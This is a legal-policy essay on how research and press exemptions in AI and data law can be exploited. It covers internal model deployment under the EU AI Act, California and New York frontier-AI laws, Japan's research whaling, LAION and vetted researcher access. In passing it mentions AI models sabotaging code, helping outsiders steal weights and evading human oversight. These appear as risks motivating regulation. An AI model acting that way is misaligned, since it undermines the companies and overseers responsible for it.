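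A model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it, for example by sabotaging the code it writes or by helping outsiders steal it. The greatest concern is models that do AI research, because if they increasingly design and train their successors, capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. A regulator that waits for a public release would see only the result of that process.

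The Act already partly covers models before they reach the market. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning society-wide risks, throughout a model's life, including its development. It is unclear whether these duties apply to a model that the company never releases, or releases only in a weaker version. If daily use by thousands of employees does not count as "putting into service" or "placing on the market", the model is legally still in development.

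### Apollo Research's argument

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that the Act can apply to internal use. It sets out four routes, which Pistillo develops in detail:

- **Putting into service.** The Act's definition includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A company that gives its European staff an internal coding agent arguably does this.
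- **Placing on the market.** This covers supply for use in a commercial activity, which could include the developer's own business.
- **Deploying.** The Act's definition of a deployer, which covers professional users of AI, does not exclude a company that built the system itself.
- **Using the output.** The Act also covers systems run outside the EU if their output is used inside it, such as when an American lab sends its research agent's results to colleagues in Paris.

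The first route is the strongest because of the words "own use". Wernick and Meding, who want the Act to apply to fewer researchers, also read "putting into service" as covering in-house systems. The second route stretches the ordinary meaning of words, and Pistillo concedes that it would remove most of the difference between the Act's two triggers.

All four routes concern AI systems, meaning a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act. An internal research agent is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so treating it as a system in service would bring few duties. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk belong to the provider of the general-purpose model inside it. The Act applies to such models only when a company places them on the market, and Article 2(1) does not mention putting them into service.

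Pistillo addresses this gap with Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An AI model that does research almost always needs such a system, because it has to run code and read files. If the argument holds, the company's own use of the system is enough to trigger the duties for the model.

### The contrary reading

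A company can answer by citing the binding text of Article 3(63), which excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before it goes on the market. A lab that runs experiments with an unreleased model could say that its work fits this description.

The company could also cite a later passage in Recital 97 that Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. Lawmakers wrote there that the duties for models should "in any case" not apply to a company's own model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

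Both sides can cite that sentence. It excuses some internal use, but its conditions would be pointless if internal use never counted as placing on the market. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, as Pistillo reports, list a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing on the market. The dispute is then whether the internal work is essential to a product. Google could presumably have sold Gemini without AlphaEvolve, at a higher cost. A model that wrote most of the code for a successor the company then sold would be much harder to call inessential. Between these cases, the answer depends on facts that only the company knows, which is the usual weakness of a purpose test.

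Apollo Research's side also relies on a recital to extend its argument from systems to models, and a recital cannot override an article. Pistillo applies that principle himself when he rejects a broader research exemption that another recital seems to offer. He can reply that Recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means, but a court might think it does more than that. The text therefore favours the view that internal use counts for systems, but whether it counts for the models inside them is an open question.

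Even a company that lost this argument could reduce its exposure. The first three routes depend on use in the EU, so an American lab could block its European staff from the internal model, though it would also have to keep the model's output from being used in the EU. In the formula for when relabelling is worthwhile, the cost of qualifying, *c*, would be the work the European staff could no longer do with the model, which may not be much for a lab with few researchers in Europe.

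A lab could also dispute when development ends. Anthropic wrote that during the late stages of training Claude Opus 4.6, it deployed snapshots of the model for "provisional internal use and evaluation", and that staff use of them grew. Apollo Research first wrote that everything up to and including the final stages of training fell outside the Act. A later version of its analysis leaves open how much of that work Article 2(8) exempts.

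### AI that does AI research

Suppose internal use does count. A lab could then turn to Article 2(6) and claim that its unreleased model does nothing but scientific research.

Pistillo thinks this would rarely work. A company that trains a general-purpose model to write code, answer customers and run experiments has not developed it specifically for science, and does not get the exemption by assigning one copy to the research department. The claim would be more plausible for a model that the company trained only for experiments. To separate scientific work from product work, he borrows two tests from the REACH rules on chemicals, the scale of the work and its purpose:

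- Scientific research would include training a small model to behave deceptively, under controlled conditions, in order to study deception. It would also include building a model to make its internal workings easier to understand.
- Product-oriented research would include finding ways to use computer chips more efficiently, or fixing weaknesses in models that the company already sells.

Pistillo himself raises an obvious counterexample to the test of scale. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous, and nobody would call it product development. The test of purpose has a worse problem, because general knowledge about AI tends to end up in products. A model might discover a new learning method during what everyone involved considers basic science, and a year later the company might build its next commercial model on it. Whether the research was scientific when it happened would depend on what the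 company expected, and the company would be the main source of evidence about that.

Article 2(6) also refers to "AI systems or AI models", and the "or" may create a loophole. A lab could build its ordinary general-purpose model into an agent designed only for scientific research. Pistillo suggests that the agent might then be exempt even though the model is not, but treats the question as open. The most important duties apply to the model, so the lab would gain little unless the agent's exemption also kept Recital 97 from bringing the model under the Act. It might, because the recital's link between system and model depends on a system going into service under the Act, and an exempt system is outside the Act.

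### California's rule on internal use

California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, avoids most of this dispute because it explicitly covers internal use. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of" their frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so internal use needed its own provision. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of these internal-use risks, by default every three months.

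A company therefore can't avoid the rule by calling its internal model a research project, because the clause does not depend on what the model is for. The rule also has little effect on universities, since it applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This entity test is much easier to apply than a test of whether science was someone's sole purpose.

California requires less of the companies it covers, though. The developer chooses its own methods and decides how much risk to accept, and the state relies mostly on what the developer reports. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes further for companies that sign it. Signatories must look for a model's ability to automate AI research, report how they have used the model to develop other models, and continue developing or using it only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. But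 those commitments apply only to models the Act covers, and whether it covers a model that never leaves the company depends on how Recital 97 is read, which is unsettled.

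## Commercial work done under a research label

A company can get commercial work treated as research in two ways. It can call its own work research, as an AI lab would if it claimed that its internal model served only science. It can also have a university or charity that really is exempt do part of the work, and then use the results. Courts have more experience with the first method, which governments have also used, and the clearest ruling on it concerns whaling.

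### Japan's research whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling. Japan objected, withdrew its objection in 1986, and began a research programme in the Antarctic the following season. It relied on Article VIII of the international whaling treaty, under which a government may permit its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers it "thinks fit". The treaty's other limits do not apply to such whaling, and the permit holders may sell the meat.

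Japan killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years under its first programme, JARPA. In 2005 it launched JARPA II without waiting for the final scientific review of the first. The new programme roughly doubled the yearly target for minke whales, added fin and humpback whales, and had no end date. Australia sued in 2010, arguing that JARPA II was not research.

*Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) summarises the International Court of Justice's judgment on whaling under permits that Japan issued. The Court first held that whether whaling is for research cannot depend simply on the view of the government that permits it.

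Australia wanted a strict definition of research, requiring achievable aims, suitable methods, peer review and no harm to whale stocks. The Court refused because those criteria described good research rather than the meaning of the treaty's words, and it offered no definition of its own. It first asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and implementation were reasonable for achieving its stated aims. JARPA II passed the first step, since its activities could "broadly be characterized as scientific research".

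The Court did not ask why Japan really wanted to hunt whales. Officials could have motives other than research without disqualifying the programme, but those motives could not justify killing more whales than the research needed. Similarly, Japan could sell the meat and spend the money on research, but it could not kill extra whales to raise the money.

This turned a question about intentions into a comparison between Japan's plan and what its ships did:

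| Species | Planned catch per year | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in 2005–06, about 450 in several later seasons, 170 in 2010–11 and 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50 | 18 in the first seven seasons together |
| Humpback | 50 | None |

Japan never revised its targets or aims to match these catches. It also told the Court that it could get meaningful results from far fewer whales, which undermined its case for needing 850. By Japan's own calculations, the targets for fin and humpback whales were too small to provide the information it wanted. The Court found no sign that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the catch. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to two peer-reviewed papers from the programme. Neither related to the programme's stated aims, and both used whales caught during a feasibility study.

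The Court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits did not qualify for the exemption, and ordered Japan to revoke them. Judge Owada dissented from both the majority's reading of the treaty and its method.

The method has an advantage over the purpose tests in the EU AI Act, such as whether a system's "sole purpose" is scientific research, because a court can apply it without knowing what anyone privately intended. But it depended on a written plan with numbers, which the treaty's rules required Japan to submit for review. A lab that claims a research exemption under the AI Act does not have to file a research plan, so a regulator might have nothing to compare with the lab's conduct. The method is also slow, since the ruling came more than eight years after JARPA II began.

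A determined party can also redesign its programme. Japan returned to the Antarctic in the 2015–16 season with a new research plan for 333 minke whales a year. In 2019 it left the treaty and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

### Duke University's laser laboratory

American patent law shows what happens when judges make a research exemption too narrow. John Madey, a physicist, had run a laser laboratory at Duke University and owned patents on some of its equipment. When Duke kept using the equipment after he left, he sued. Duke relied on the experimental use defence, which judges had created to protect people who use an invention only to experiment with it. The trial judge thought the defence covered non-profit research and expected Madey to prove that Duke's work was something else.

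In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, disagreed on both points. It held that Duke had to prove its defence, and that being a non-profit university was not enough. According to UNCTAD's summary of the ruling, the defence covers only amusement, idle curiosity and strictly philosophical inquiry, and excludes anything done "in furtherance of the alleged infringer's legitimate business", whether or not it is done for profit. The judges sent the case back to the trial court to apply this narrower defence.

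Research and teaching are a university's business, so very little of its work could qualify for the defence. The rule began as a response to commercial work presented as research. In a 1984 case against Bolar, a drug company that wanted to test a generic medicine before the patent ran out, the same court refused to excuse infringement "in the guise of 'scientific inquiry'" when the inquiry had substantial commercial purposes. Yew and colleagues note that several defendants have failed to use the defence for work that brought in revenue. By 2002 the court was applying similar reasoning to a laboratory whose research was not in doubt.

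The International Court of Justice asked whether the work fitted its scientific aims, while the Federal Circuit asked whether the work served the institution doing it. Under the Federal Circuit's test, Japan would have lost much sooner, but so would a university marine biologist who needed tissue from five whales. In 1984, Congress avoided this problem for medicines by exempting a specific activity, the tests a company needs to get a drug approved.

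### LAION's image collection

LAION, a German non-profit association, published a free collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs that anyone can use to train AI models. This fit the purpose stated in its statutes, which is to promote research. Companies then used the collection to build commercial products. Even a perfect version of the whaling test would reveal little wrong here, because publishing a large open dataset is a reasonable way to achieve the aim of providing one.

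Whether LAION could legally make the collection depends on two exceptions in the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Both cover text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material to find patterns and other information:

- Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as museums, copy works they have lawful access to for scientific research. Copyright owners cannot opt out.
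- Article 4 lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for mining, including for profit, unless the owner has reserved that use. For works published online, the owner has to make the reservation in a form that machines can read.

According to Reed Smith's *Text and data mining in EU*, the European Commission's 2016 proposal contained only the exception for research. Lawmakers added the general exception a few weeks before they adopted the directive, under pressure from the technology sector, and gave copyright owners the opt-out in return. Bersh (2024), in *An Exceptional Formality Under Berne*, argues that the opt-out breaks the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, because authors should not have to do anything to keep their rights. Because the research exception has no opt-out, a company has a lot to gain if it, or someone acting on its behalf, can use that exception.

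The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION over one of his pictures. In 2021 LAION had taken a list of image addresses and descriptions from an American dataset, downloaded each image, and used software to check whether the description matched. It published the addresses and descriptions of the images that matched, but not the images themselves. LAION had downloaded a preview of Kneschke's photograph from a stock photo agency's website, which prohibited access by bots.

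The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024. IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) notes that the case concerned only the copying needed to make the dataset, not the training of any model. Kneschke appealed and lost again on 10 December 2025, in a ruling that Technology's Legal Edge (2025) says contains important guidelines for AI training and data mining.

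The appeal judges found that two copyright exceptions independently covered LAION, according to a press release from Germany's Federal Court of Justice in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). The general exception applied because Kneschke had not shown that the agency's ban, written in ordinary language, was machine-readable in 2021. The research exception applied because building the dataset was a methodical and verifiable process aimed at future knowledge. The judges accepted that commercial AI companies could use the dataset too, which they thought was inherent in making results available to everyone through open publication.

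Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* calls the research exception "broad and unrestricted". That is fair in that rightsholders cannot opt out of it, but the directive limits who counts as a research organisation. A body does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. LAION's open release of its dataset helped it meet this test, because anyone could download it.

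Kneschke then went to the Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. His lawyer argued that comparing one image with one description is not data mining, while LAION's lawyer called it a model example of data mining, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. The presiding judge stressed that only the making of the dataset was at issue, whether or not anyone later trained a model on it. He also said the court would have to refer any open questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice. The decision is due on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

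### The charge of data laundering

In 2022 the technology writer Andy Baio called arrangements like this "data laundering". One of his main examples was the image generator Stable Diffusion. University researchers in Munich had helped develop it, using LAION's data and computing power from Stability AI, the company that launched it. Stability AI had also helped fund LAION. In a passage quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2022), Baio wrote that leaving data collection and model training to non-commercial bodies "allows corporations to avoid accountability and potential legal liability". He added that it was unclear whether training on copyrighted material was infringement, but that infringement would be harder to argue if the work had been done in a non-commercial setting.

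The Hamburg judges reasoned that a public good does not become a cover for commercial work just because companies also use it. A university that publishes a cancer study keeps its research status when a drug company reads it. If the exemption ended whenever a business found the results useful, it would exclude valuable research of this kind.

A second reply is that LAION's exemption does not pass to the companies. The collection contains links, so a company that wants to train on the pictures has to download them itself. It then makes its own copies and needs its own legal basis, which in the EU is usually Article 4, the general mining exception that lets rights holders opt out. Article 4 may not cover all of the copying. In GEMA's case against OpenAI over song lyrics, a Munich court held in 2025 that the article covers copying to build a training dataset but not copying in the training of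 the model, according to Bayern.Recht's summary (2025). An appeal is pending.

This reply is convincing for data collection, where a company that uses LAION's work saves a lot of sorting but is still responsible for the copies it makes. It is much less convincing when a university also does the training, because the company then receives a finished model and may never have copied any photographs. A photographer could sue the university, which would plead the research exception. The photographer could instead argue that the model itself contains copies of the pictures, but that is hard to prove for one photograph among billions.

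Open publication also favours users with a great deal of computing power. Anyone can download LAION's collection, but only those users can train a large model on it. A company among them gets most of the benefit without preferential access, so the directive's limit does not affect it.

### The quiz behind Cambridge Analytica

LAION made its results public, but Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, collected data for a paying client. In 2014 his company offered Facebook users a personality quiz in an app that Facebook understood to be for academic research. About 270,000 people installed it, and Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect information about their friends, who had not consented. Kogan's company gave the data to its client, the parent company of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.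 Facebook estimated in 2018 that the data covered up to 87 million people.

Facebook said Kogan had broken its rules by passing on the data. Kogan said his app's terms had allowed commercial use and nobody at Facebook had objected. Both accounts may be right, since Facebook did little to check what developers wrote or did. When the press reported the transfer in 2015, Facebook removed the app and asked the recipients to certify that they had deleted the data. Reporters found in 2018 that some of it still existed.

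The EU copyright directive's limit on preferential access targets roughly this kind of arrangement, in which an academic works for one company and the public gets nothing. But applying it requires someone to read the contract. Facebook could have demanded Kogan's contract but relied on written promises instead. It then tightened access to its data for all developers, which also hindered researchers who had never sold anything.

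### New York's attempt to follow the model

New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the largest AI models, originally covered both exempt research and what happened to its results. The 2025 text did not treat accredited colleges and universities as large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research. But if anyone transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none, the recipient became the large developer and took on all the duties. This wording is no longer the law, though it is still on the New York State Senate's website.

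When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she said it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" and that she had agreed on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and that they align the act with California's law. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the old article. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, keeps an exemption for universities, and contains no transfer clause.

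The new act applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall on developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California uses the same two thresholds.

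Suppose a private university in New York trains such a model as academic research, at a cost of more than $100 million (the spending threshold in the 2025 text). A company that has never trained a frontier model wants to sell access to it. Whether the company has to answer for the model depends on how it gets it:

| How the company gets the model | 2025 text | Text in force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
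| Exclusive licence, with the university keeping ownership | Not covered | Not covered, unless its own training passes the threshold |
| Sale of all rights to a spin-out founded by the researchers | Covered | Probably not covered, unless its own training passes the threshold |
| Open release that anyone can download | Not covered | Not covered, unless its own training passes the threshold |

The 2025 clause would have missed most deals of this kind, because universities usually license their inventions and keep ownership. Even a sale could have escaped the clause if the university had kept a right to resell the model, or perhaps just to use it in teaching. Under both texts, the university itself might become liable, since granting a commercial licence is hard to describe as academic research. It would then bear the duties despite having little control over how the company uses the model.

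In the spin-out's case, the old clause worked as intended. Under the new text, the spin-out can argue that it has not trained anything. The wording favours the spin-out even if it retrained the model slightly, because the definition of a developer refers to computing power that "the person has used", and the university used nearly all of it. A court could disagree, since the act counts the original training run together with any later modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so even slight retraining might seem to bring the spin-out to the threshold.

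Even if the state won that argument, it would gain little, because the act's civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large frontier developers. A new company will not have the $500 million in revenue needed to qualify as one. A spin-out that the university still controls is an exception, because the university's revenue would also count.

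An open release gives everyone a licence but transfers full rights to nobody, so the old clause would have had no effect. Publishing a model is also ordinary academic practice, so the university would have a good claim to stay exempt, which is the same problem as with LAION. The gap may be acceptable, since outsiders can at least examine a model they can download. But the act covers catastrophic risks, such as help with building biological weapons, and those risks are no smaller when a university publishes the model.

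The new text still covers some of what the old clause covered. A buyer that is already a large frontier developer must have a safety framework for its frontier models, presumably including any it buys. So the gap mainly benefits companies that have never trained a frontier model. Large developers must also renew a disclosure statement with the state whenever ownership of a frontier model changes, but an exempt university has no statement to renew.

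The exemption has also become uneven. It applies to universities only if they are in New York, and only for academic research, so a private university in another state could be subject to the law for the same work if its model operated in New York. Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York universities and research institutions, is exempt whether or not its work is research.

Very few universities could pay for a training run of this size, so a company that wanted to use the exemption would probably have to fund it. The new text may help the state because it covers anyone who "initiated the training" of a frontier model. A company that ordered the run and supplied the computers would have trouble denying that it initiated the training, but one that made a general donation to the university's AI laboratory and licensed the model a year later could deny it much more plausibly.

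## Drafting exemptions that are hard to exploit

New York's legislators could still hold a company responsible for a frontier model that it paid a university to train. They could define "developer" to include any company that pays more than half the cost of the training run, or any company for whose benefit the university trains the model. A sponsor could avoid the first definition by paying 49%. The second would also cover that sponsor, but a company that gave a laboratory money without seeking a deal could not be sure whether the law covered it until a judge had ruled.

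Legal scholars call the half-cost wording a rule and the wording about benefit a standard. Kaplow (1992) compared the two in *Rules Versus Standards*. A rule usually takes more work to write, because legislators have to settle the details in advance. A standard takes more work afterwards, because people have to guess what it means before they act and judges have to apply it to what they did. People are also more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires.

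Precise rules suit everyday questions, such as whether a newspaper may show a fake video in a report about it. But they also let people who falsely label their work as journalism or research see exactly how far they can go. The tax scholar David Weisbach argued in 1999 that precise tax rules work better with a broad anti-abuse standard behind them, because legislators can then keep the rules short and leave unusual cases to judges. Without such a standard, taxpayers structure unusual transactions to get the best treatment under the rules, and legislators respond with ever more detailed rules.

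Drafters of AI laws can copy this arrangement, but the uncertainty of a standard does more damage in a law about speech, because a careful publisher may drop a story, as *The View* dropped its interviews with candidates. News exemptions should therefore rely mostly on rules, while exemptions from safety requirements can use standards more.

Most of the other tools change one term in the formula for when relabelling is worthwhile: what the exemption saves (*K*), what it costs to qualify (*c*), the chance that a challenge succeeds (*p*) or the penalty (*F*).

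### Making the exemption worth less

Lawmakers can exempt people from some duties instead of the whole law, and the EU AI Act has exemptions of both kinds. Its exemption for systems built solely for science removes every obligation in the Act. Its exemption for general-purpose models that companies publish under a free licence removes only some of the documentation duties. Yew and colleagues note that these companies must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. They also describe "open-washing", in which a firm calls a model open but withholds parts of it or restricts the licence. Under the partial exemption, a firm that does this avoids only some of the documentation duties.

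Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, point out that a company building a high-risk product on an open model needs that paperwork to meet its own duties. A large firm can also release an open model without reporting how much energy its training used. They propose keeping the exemption only for small and medium-sized companies. That is an entity test, but it is easy to check because it depends on staff numbers and finances.

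Attaching a condition to an exemption also lowers *K*. For news, the obvious condition is the one in Connecticut's bill, which let an outlet show a deepfake if it told the audience what it was. For research, it is publication. Yew and colleagues cite Liane Colonna's argument that it would be inequitable to claim the research exemption while keeping the results private. A firm could easily meet a publication requirement by publishing a paper without the code, or methods that only its own hardware can run. The requirement could also do harm, since a team that finds a way to make a model help with a biological weapon should not publish it. The law could let such a team give its results to the regulator instead.

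### Ending the exemption when the use changes

The AI Act's research exemptions end when a product reaches customers or patients. Under a related provision, anyone who repurposes a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the original provider's duties. These provisions keep a laboratory tool from becoming a hospital's diagnostic system without anyone checking it.

An exemption can end too early: a university group, for example, may lose it by uploading its system. Hacker and colleagues would amend the Act so that the scientific exemption explicitly covers publishing a model purely for research.

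The duties can also pass to someone who lacks the information to meet them. The original provider of a high-risk system has to help whoever takes over its duties, but Hacker and colleagues found no equivalent duty on the supplier of a general-purpose model inside the system. The Act requires the supplier and the company now responsible for the system to sign an agreement about information and technical help. By their reading, authorities can fine the supplier for not signing the agreement but not for failing to help. A small company could therefore be fully responsible for a model while knowing almost nothing about how it was trained.

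Yew and colleagues expect some suppliers to describe a system's intended purpose very narrowly, so that a customer who uses it for anything else becomes the responsible party. A clause that ends an exemption when a system is transferred should therefore also require the original developer to hand over its records.

### Requiring several tests at once

A relabeller has to pass all three parts of the US press exemption's test, which raises *c*. But each added part also gives genuine claimants another way to fail. If each of the three parts wrongly fails 5% of genuine claimants, and the errors are independent, about 14% of genuine claimants fail at least one part. A relabeller with an independent 50% chance on each part passes all three one time in eight. In real tests the parts overlap, so both effects are usually smaller.

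Napoli wants the FEC to make its tests more precise. He would define a press entity as an organisation that devotes at least half its budget, or perhaps its workforce, to journalism. He advises against requiring a minimum number of stories, because small newsrooms publish irregularly and AI can produce any number cheaply. He cites a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article whose writer built a self-running AI propaganda site for $105.

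The half-budget rule would be easy to apply but would do little about the cases that worry him. Courier Newsroom would pass because it produced only news. Massachusetts Citizens for Life would probably fail even for its ordinary newsletter, which the Supreme Court was willing to assume was exempt. The rule therefore favours political groups that can afford a separate company over those that publish from the same office.

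Napoli's proposal on ownership is better: the FEC itself would trace the money behind an outlet, which it could do without judging any article. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center did this for Metric Media, the conservative network, using tax records and tools that security analysts use to link websites, but few complainants have the resources to do the same. The proposal would not have changed the result for Courier, though, because its owner was not a political committee.

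For outlets that politicians do own, Napoli would also have the FEC chart their output over many months to see whether they stop publishing between elections. The FEC would measure the tone of coverage as well as the amount, since an outlet could otherwise appear balanced by giving half its space to praising one candidate and half to attacking the other. It could also refuse to treat as "bona fide" any story that independent fact-checkers had shown to be false.

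The fact-checking idea is the weakest of these. Fact-checkers rarely look at small local papers, and a candidate's legal position would depend on private organisations that nobody appointed. Charting an outlet's output over time is more promising, and it would have exposed Metric Media's dormant months. But Napoli reserves it for politically owned outlets, so the FEC would first have to prove who owned the network. If the FEC charted every outlet, it might also catch a volunteer-run site that covers only elections.

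### Proof, records and penalties

An exemption claim is easier to challenge later if the claimant has to keep records. Under the AI Act, if a company with a product in a high-risk area, such as recruitment, concludes that the product is not high-risk, it must write down its reasons before selling it and show them to the authorities on request. Even a self-serving document helps, because an authority can compare it with what the company did next, as the International Court of Justice compared Japan's whaling plan with its catches.

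The law also has to settle what happens when there are no records. To trace faults in general-purpose models, Hacker and colleagues suggest that companies could voluntarily deposit a reference copy, which would later show whether a fault came from the original or from someone's changes to it. If a company had deposited nothing, courts would presume that the original was defective until the company proved otherwise. A research exemption could similarly require a lab without a dated research plan to prove that it was not developing a product.

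U.S. courts would probably reject that approach in a news exemption. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court struck down a California procedure that required veterans seeking a tax exemption to show that they did not advocate overthrowing the government. The Court reasoned that people who must prove their speech is lawful will avoid saying things that are legal. The LGIS case had the opposite problem, because the FEC left the complainants to prove who owned the Illinois newspapers. In a news case, the agency should bear the burden of proof, as long as it has the power to demand company records and uses it.

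Penalties for false claims raise *F* only for people who make a claim. The AI Act allows fines of up to 7.5 million euros or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower for small firms, for giving misleading information to an authority that asked for it. A firm that treats itself as exempt without telling anyone, and is never asked about it, has made no false claim to penalize. Lawmakers can fix this by requiring a signed statement from anyone who uses the exemption, as Connecticut's bill did for buyers of political advertising.

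Heavy penalties also frighten honest people whose cases are doubtful. US tax law handles this well. A taxpayer who loses a tax benefit because the transaction had no real economic substance pays a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax if they disclosed the transaction, or 40% if they did not. An AI law could likewise reduce or waive the fine for a lab that openly filed an arguable claim.

### General clauses against circumvention

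Some laws forbid avoidance in general terms. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online companies, prohibits companies from splitting up their services to stay below the size at which its rules apply. The US Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into the tax code in 2010. Under it, a transaction counts only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from the tax effect, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving tax.

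A clause of this kind would let the authority count fifty websites as one when their owner spreads automated articles across them and names the same person as editor of each. It would also cover many schemes that nobody has thought of yet.

Judges apply anti-abuse clauses inconsistently. In *The substantive canons of tax law*, Choi explains that the usual anti-abuse tests tell judges to weigh the facts of the taxpayer's case and ignore the tax statute at issue, but some judges consider the statute anyway. Choi would treat the tests as presumptions that a statute's text or purpose can rebut. A judge would then presume that a contrived arrangement does not qualify for an AI exemption, unless the exemption's wording or aim showed that lawmakers had meant to allow it. A university that set up a separate company for research might keep its exemption, while a software firm that renamed its product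 team would lose it.

A general clause would do more harm than good in a news exemption, because an official would have to decide whether someone had started a publication mainly to gain the exemption. The FEC has avoided that question about motive.

Yew and colleagues prefer specific clarifications, such as a statement in the AI Act or in technical specifications that adding a person or some ordinary software on top of an AI system does not remove it from the Act's scope. They also want technical standards to add criteria that keep each exemption close to its original aim, for example by specifying what a company must release before it can call a model open source.

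It would be safer to set an exemption's limits in amendments or official guidelines than in standards. A company that follows the Act's official standards is presumed to meet its duties, but a standard cannot change whom the Act exempts. Hacker and colleagues add that the standards were already late in November 2025 and that large companies dominate the committees that write them. The firms with the most to gain from a generous exemption would help to draft its limits.

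### Vetting researchers in advance

All the tools so far let claimants decide for themselves whether they qualify, until someone challenges them. The alternative is to have an official approve each claimant first, as the EU has tried under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. Article 40 gives researchers access to online platforms' data rather than exempting them from a rule, but officials still have to decide who is really doing research.

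A "vetted researcher" can get data that the largest platforms and search engines do not publish, such as figures on which posts users have reported. *Data access for vetted researchers*, from the Bulgarian regulator CRC, reproduces the law's wording, which limits access to research with the "sole purpose" of understanding risks to society in the EU and the measures against them. The AI Act's research exemption has a similar purpose test, but here a regulator examines the purpose before the researcher gets any data.

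Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, an independent authority that assesses applications for platform data. Researchers can apply to their own country's coordinator, but the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base, usually Ireland, makes the final decision. If the Irish regulator approves an application, it orders the platform to provide the data. It can withdraw access at any time, according to the law firm Matheson's 2026 guide, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

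The conditions appear in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), two of the first applicants, describe how their team fared against these conditions. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok affected Romania's 2024 presidential election.

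| Condition | Abuse it can prevent | Result for the Dutch team |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | A company or campaign that calls itself an institute | Failed |
| Independence from commercial interests | An academic who works for a client | Failed: too little explanation |
| Disclosure of funding | A hidden sponsor | Passed |
| Security and confidentiality | Leaks and resale | Failed: too little proof |
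| Only the data and periods the project needs | Collecting everything about everyone | Failed: too little justification |
| A study of risks to society in the EU | Market research | Passed |
| Free publication of results | Private use of the findings | Failed: unclear how publication would respect data protection |

These conditions would have hindered Aleksandr Kogan, who collected Facebook data for a political consultancy's parent company. He would have had to disclose his client, and the regulator could have asked for the contract.

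The members of the Dutch team worked full-time at universities but failed to prove it because they sent documents in a language the Irish regulator does not accept. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and were refused about 80 working days later, on 19 February 2026. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the publication of Ireland's guidance for applicants the next day.

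Goanta and Iamnitchi do not think the standard is too high for such sensitive data. They blame themselves for treating a legal procedure like a grant application, and they warn that hasty applications lengthen the queue for everyone. They advise involving the university's lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start. That is sensible, but it means a rich university can pass more easily than a poor one with an equally honest project.

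By 19 May 2026, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The low number after nearly seven months suggests that the procedure discourages researchers, but it was new, and many may have been waiting to see what happened to others.

Researchers without an institution cannot be vetted. The law takes its definition of a research organisation from the EU's copyright directive, which LAION relied on. A non-profit can qualify if research is its main aim, but a freelance reporter cannot. Her remaining option is a separate route to public data. According to *Researchers’ access to data*, from the Romanian regulator ANCOM, this route is open to researchers at non-profit bodies and does not require vetted status. She must still disclose her funding,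 protect the data and be independent of commercial interests.

That route requires her to apply to the platform itself, which may not want the research done. The Commission cites its fine against X as an example of enforcing the public-data duty. Even a cooperative platform would not have to show her the posts users had reported or its internal moderation rules, which the Dutch team had asked for.

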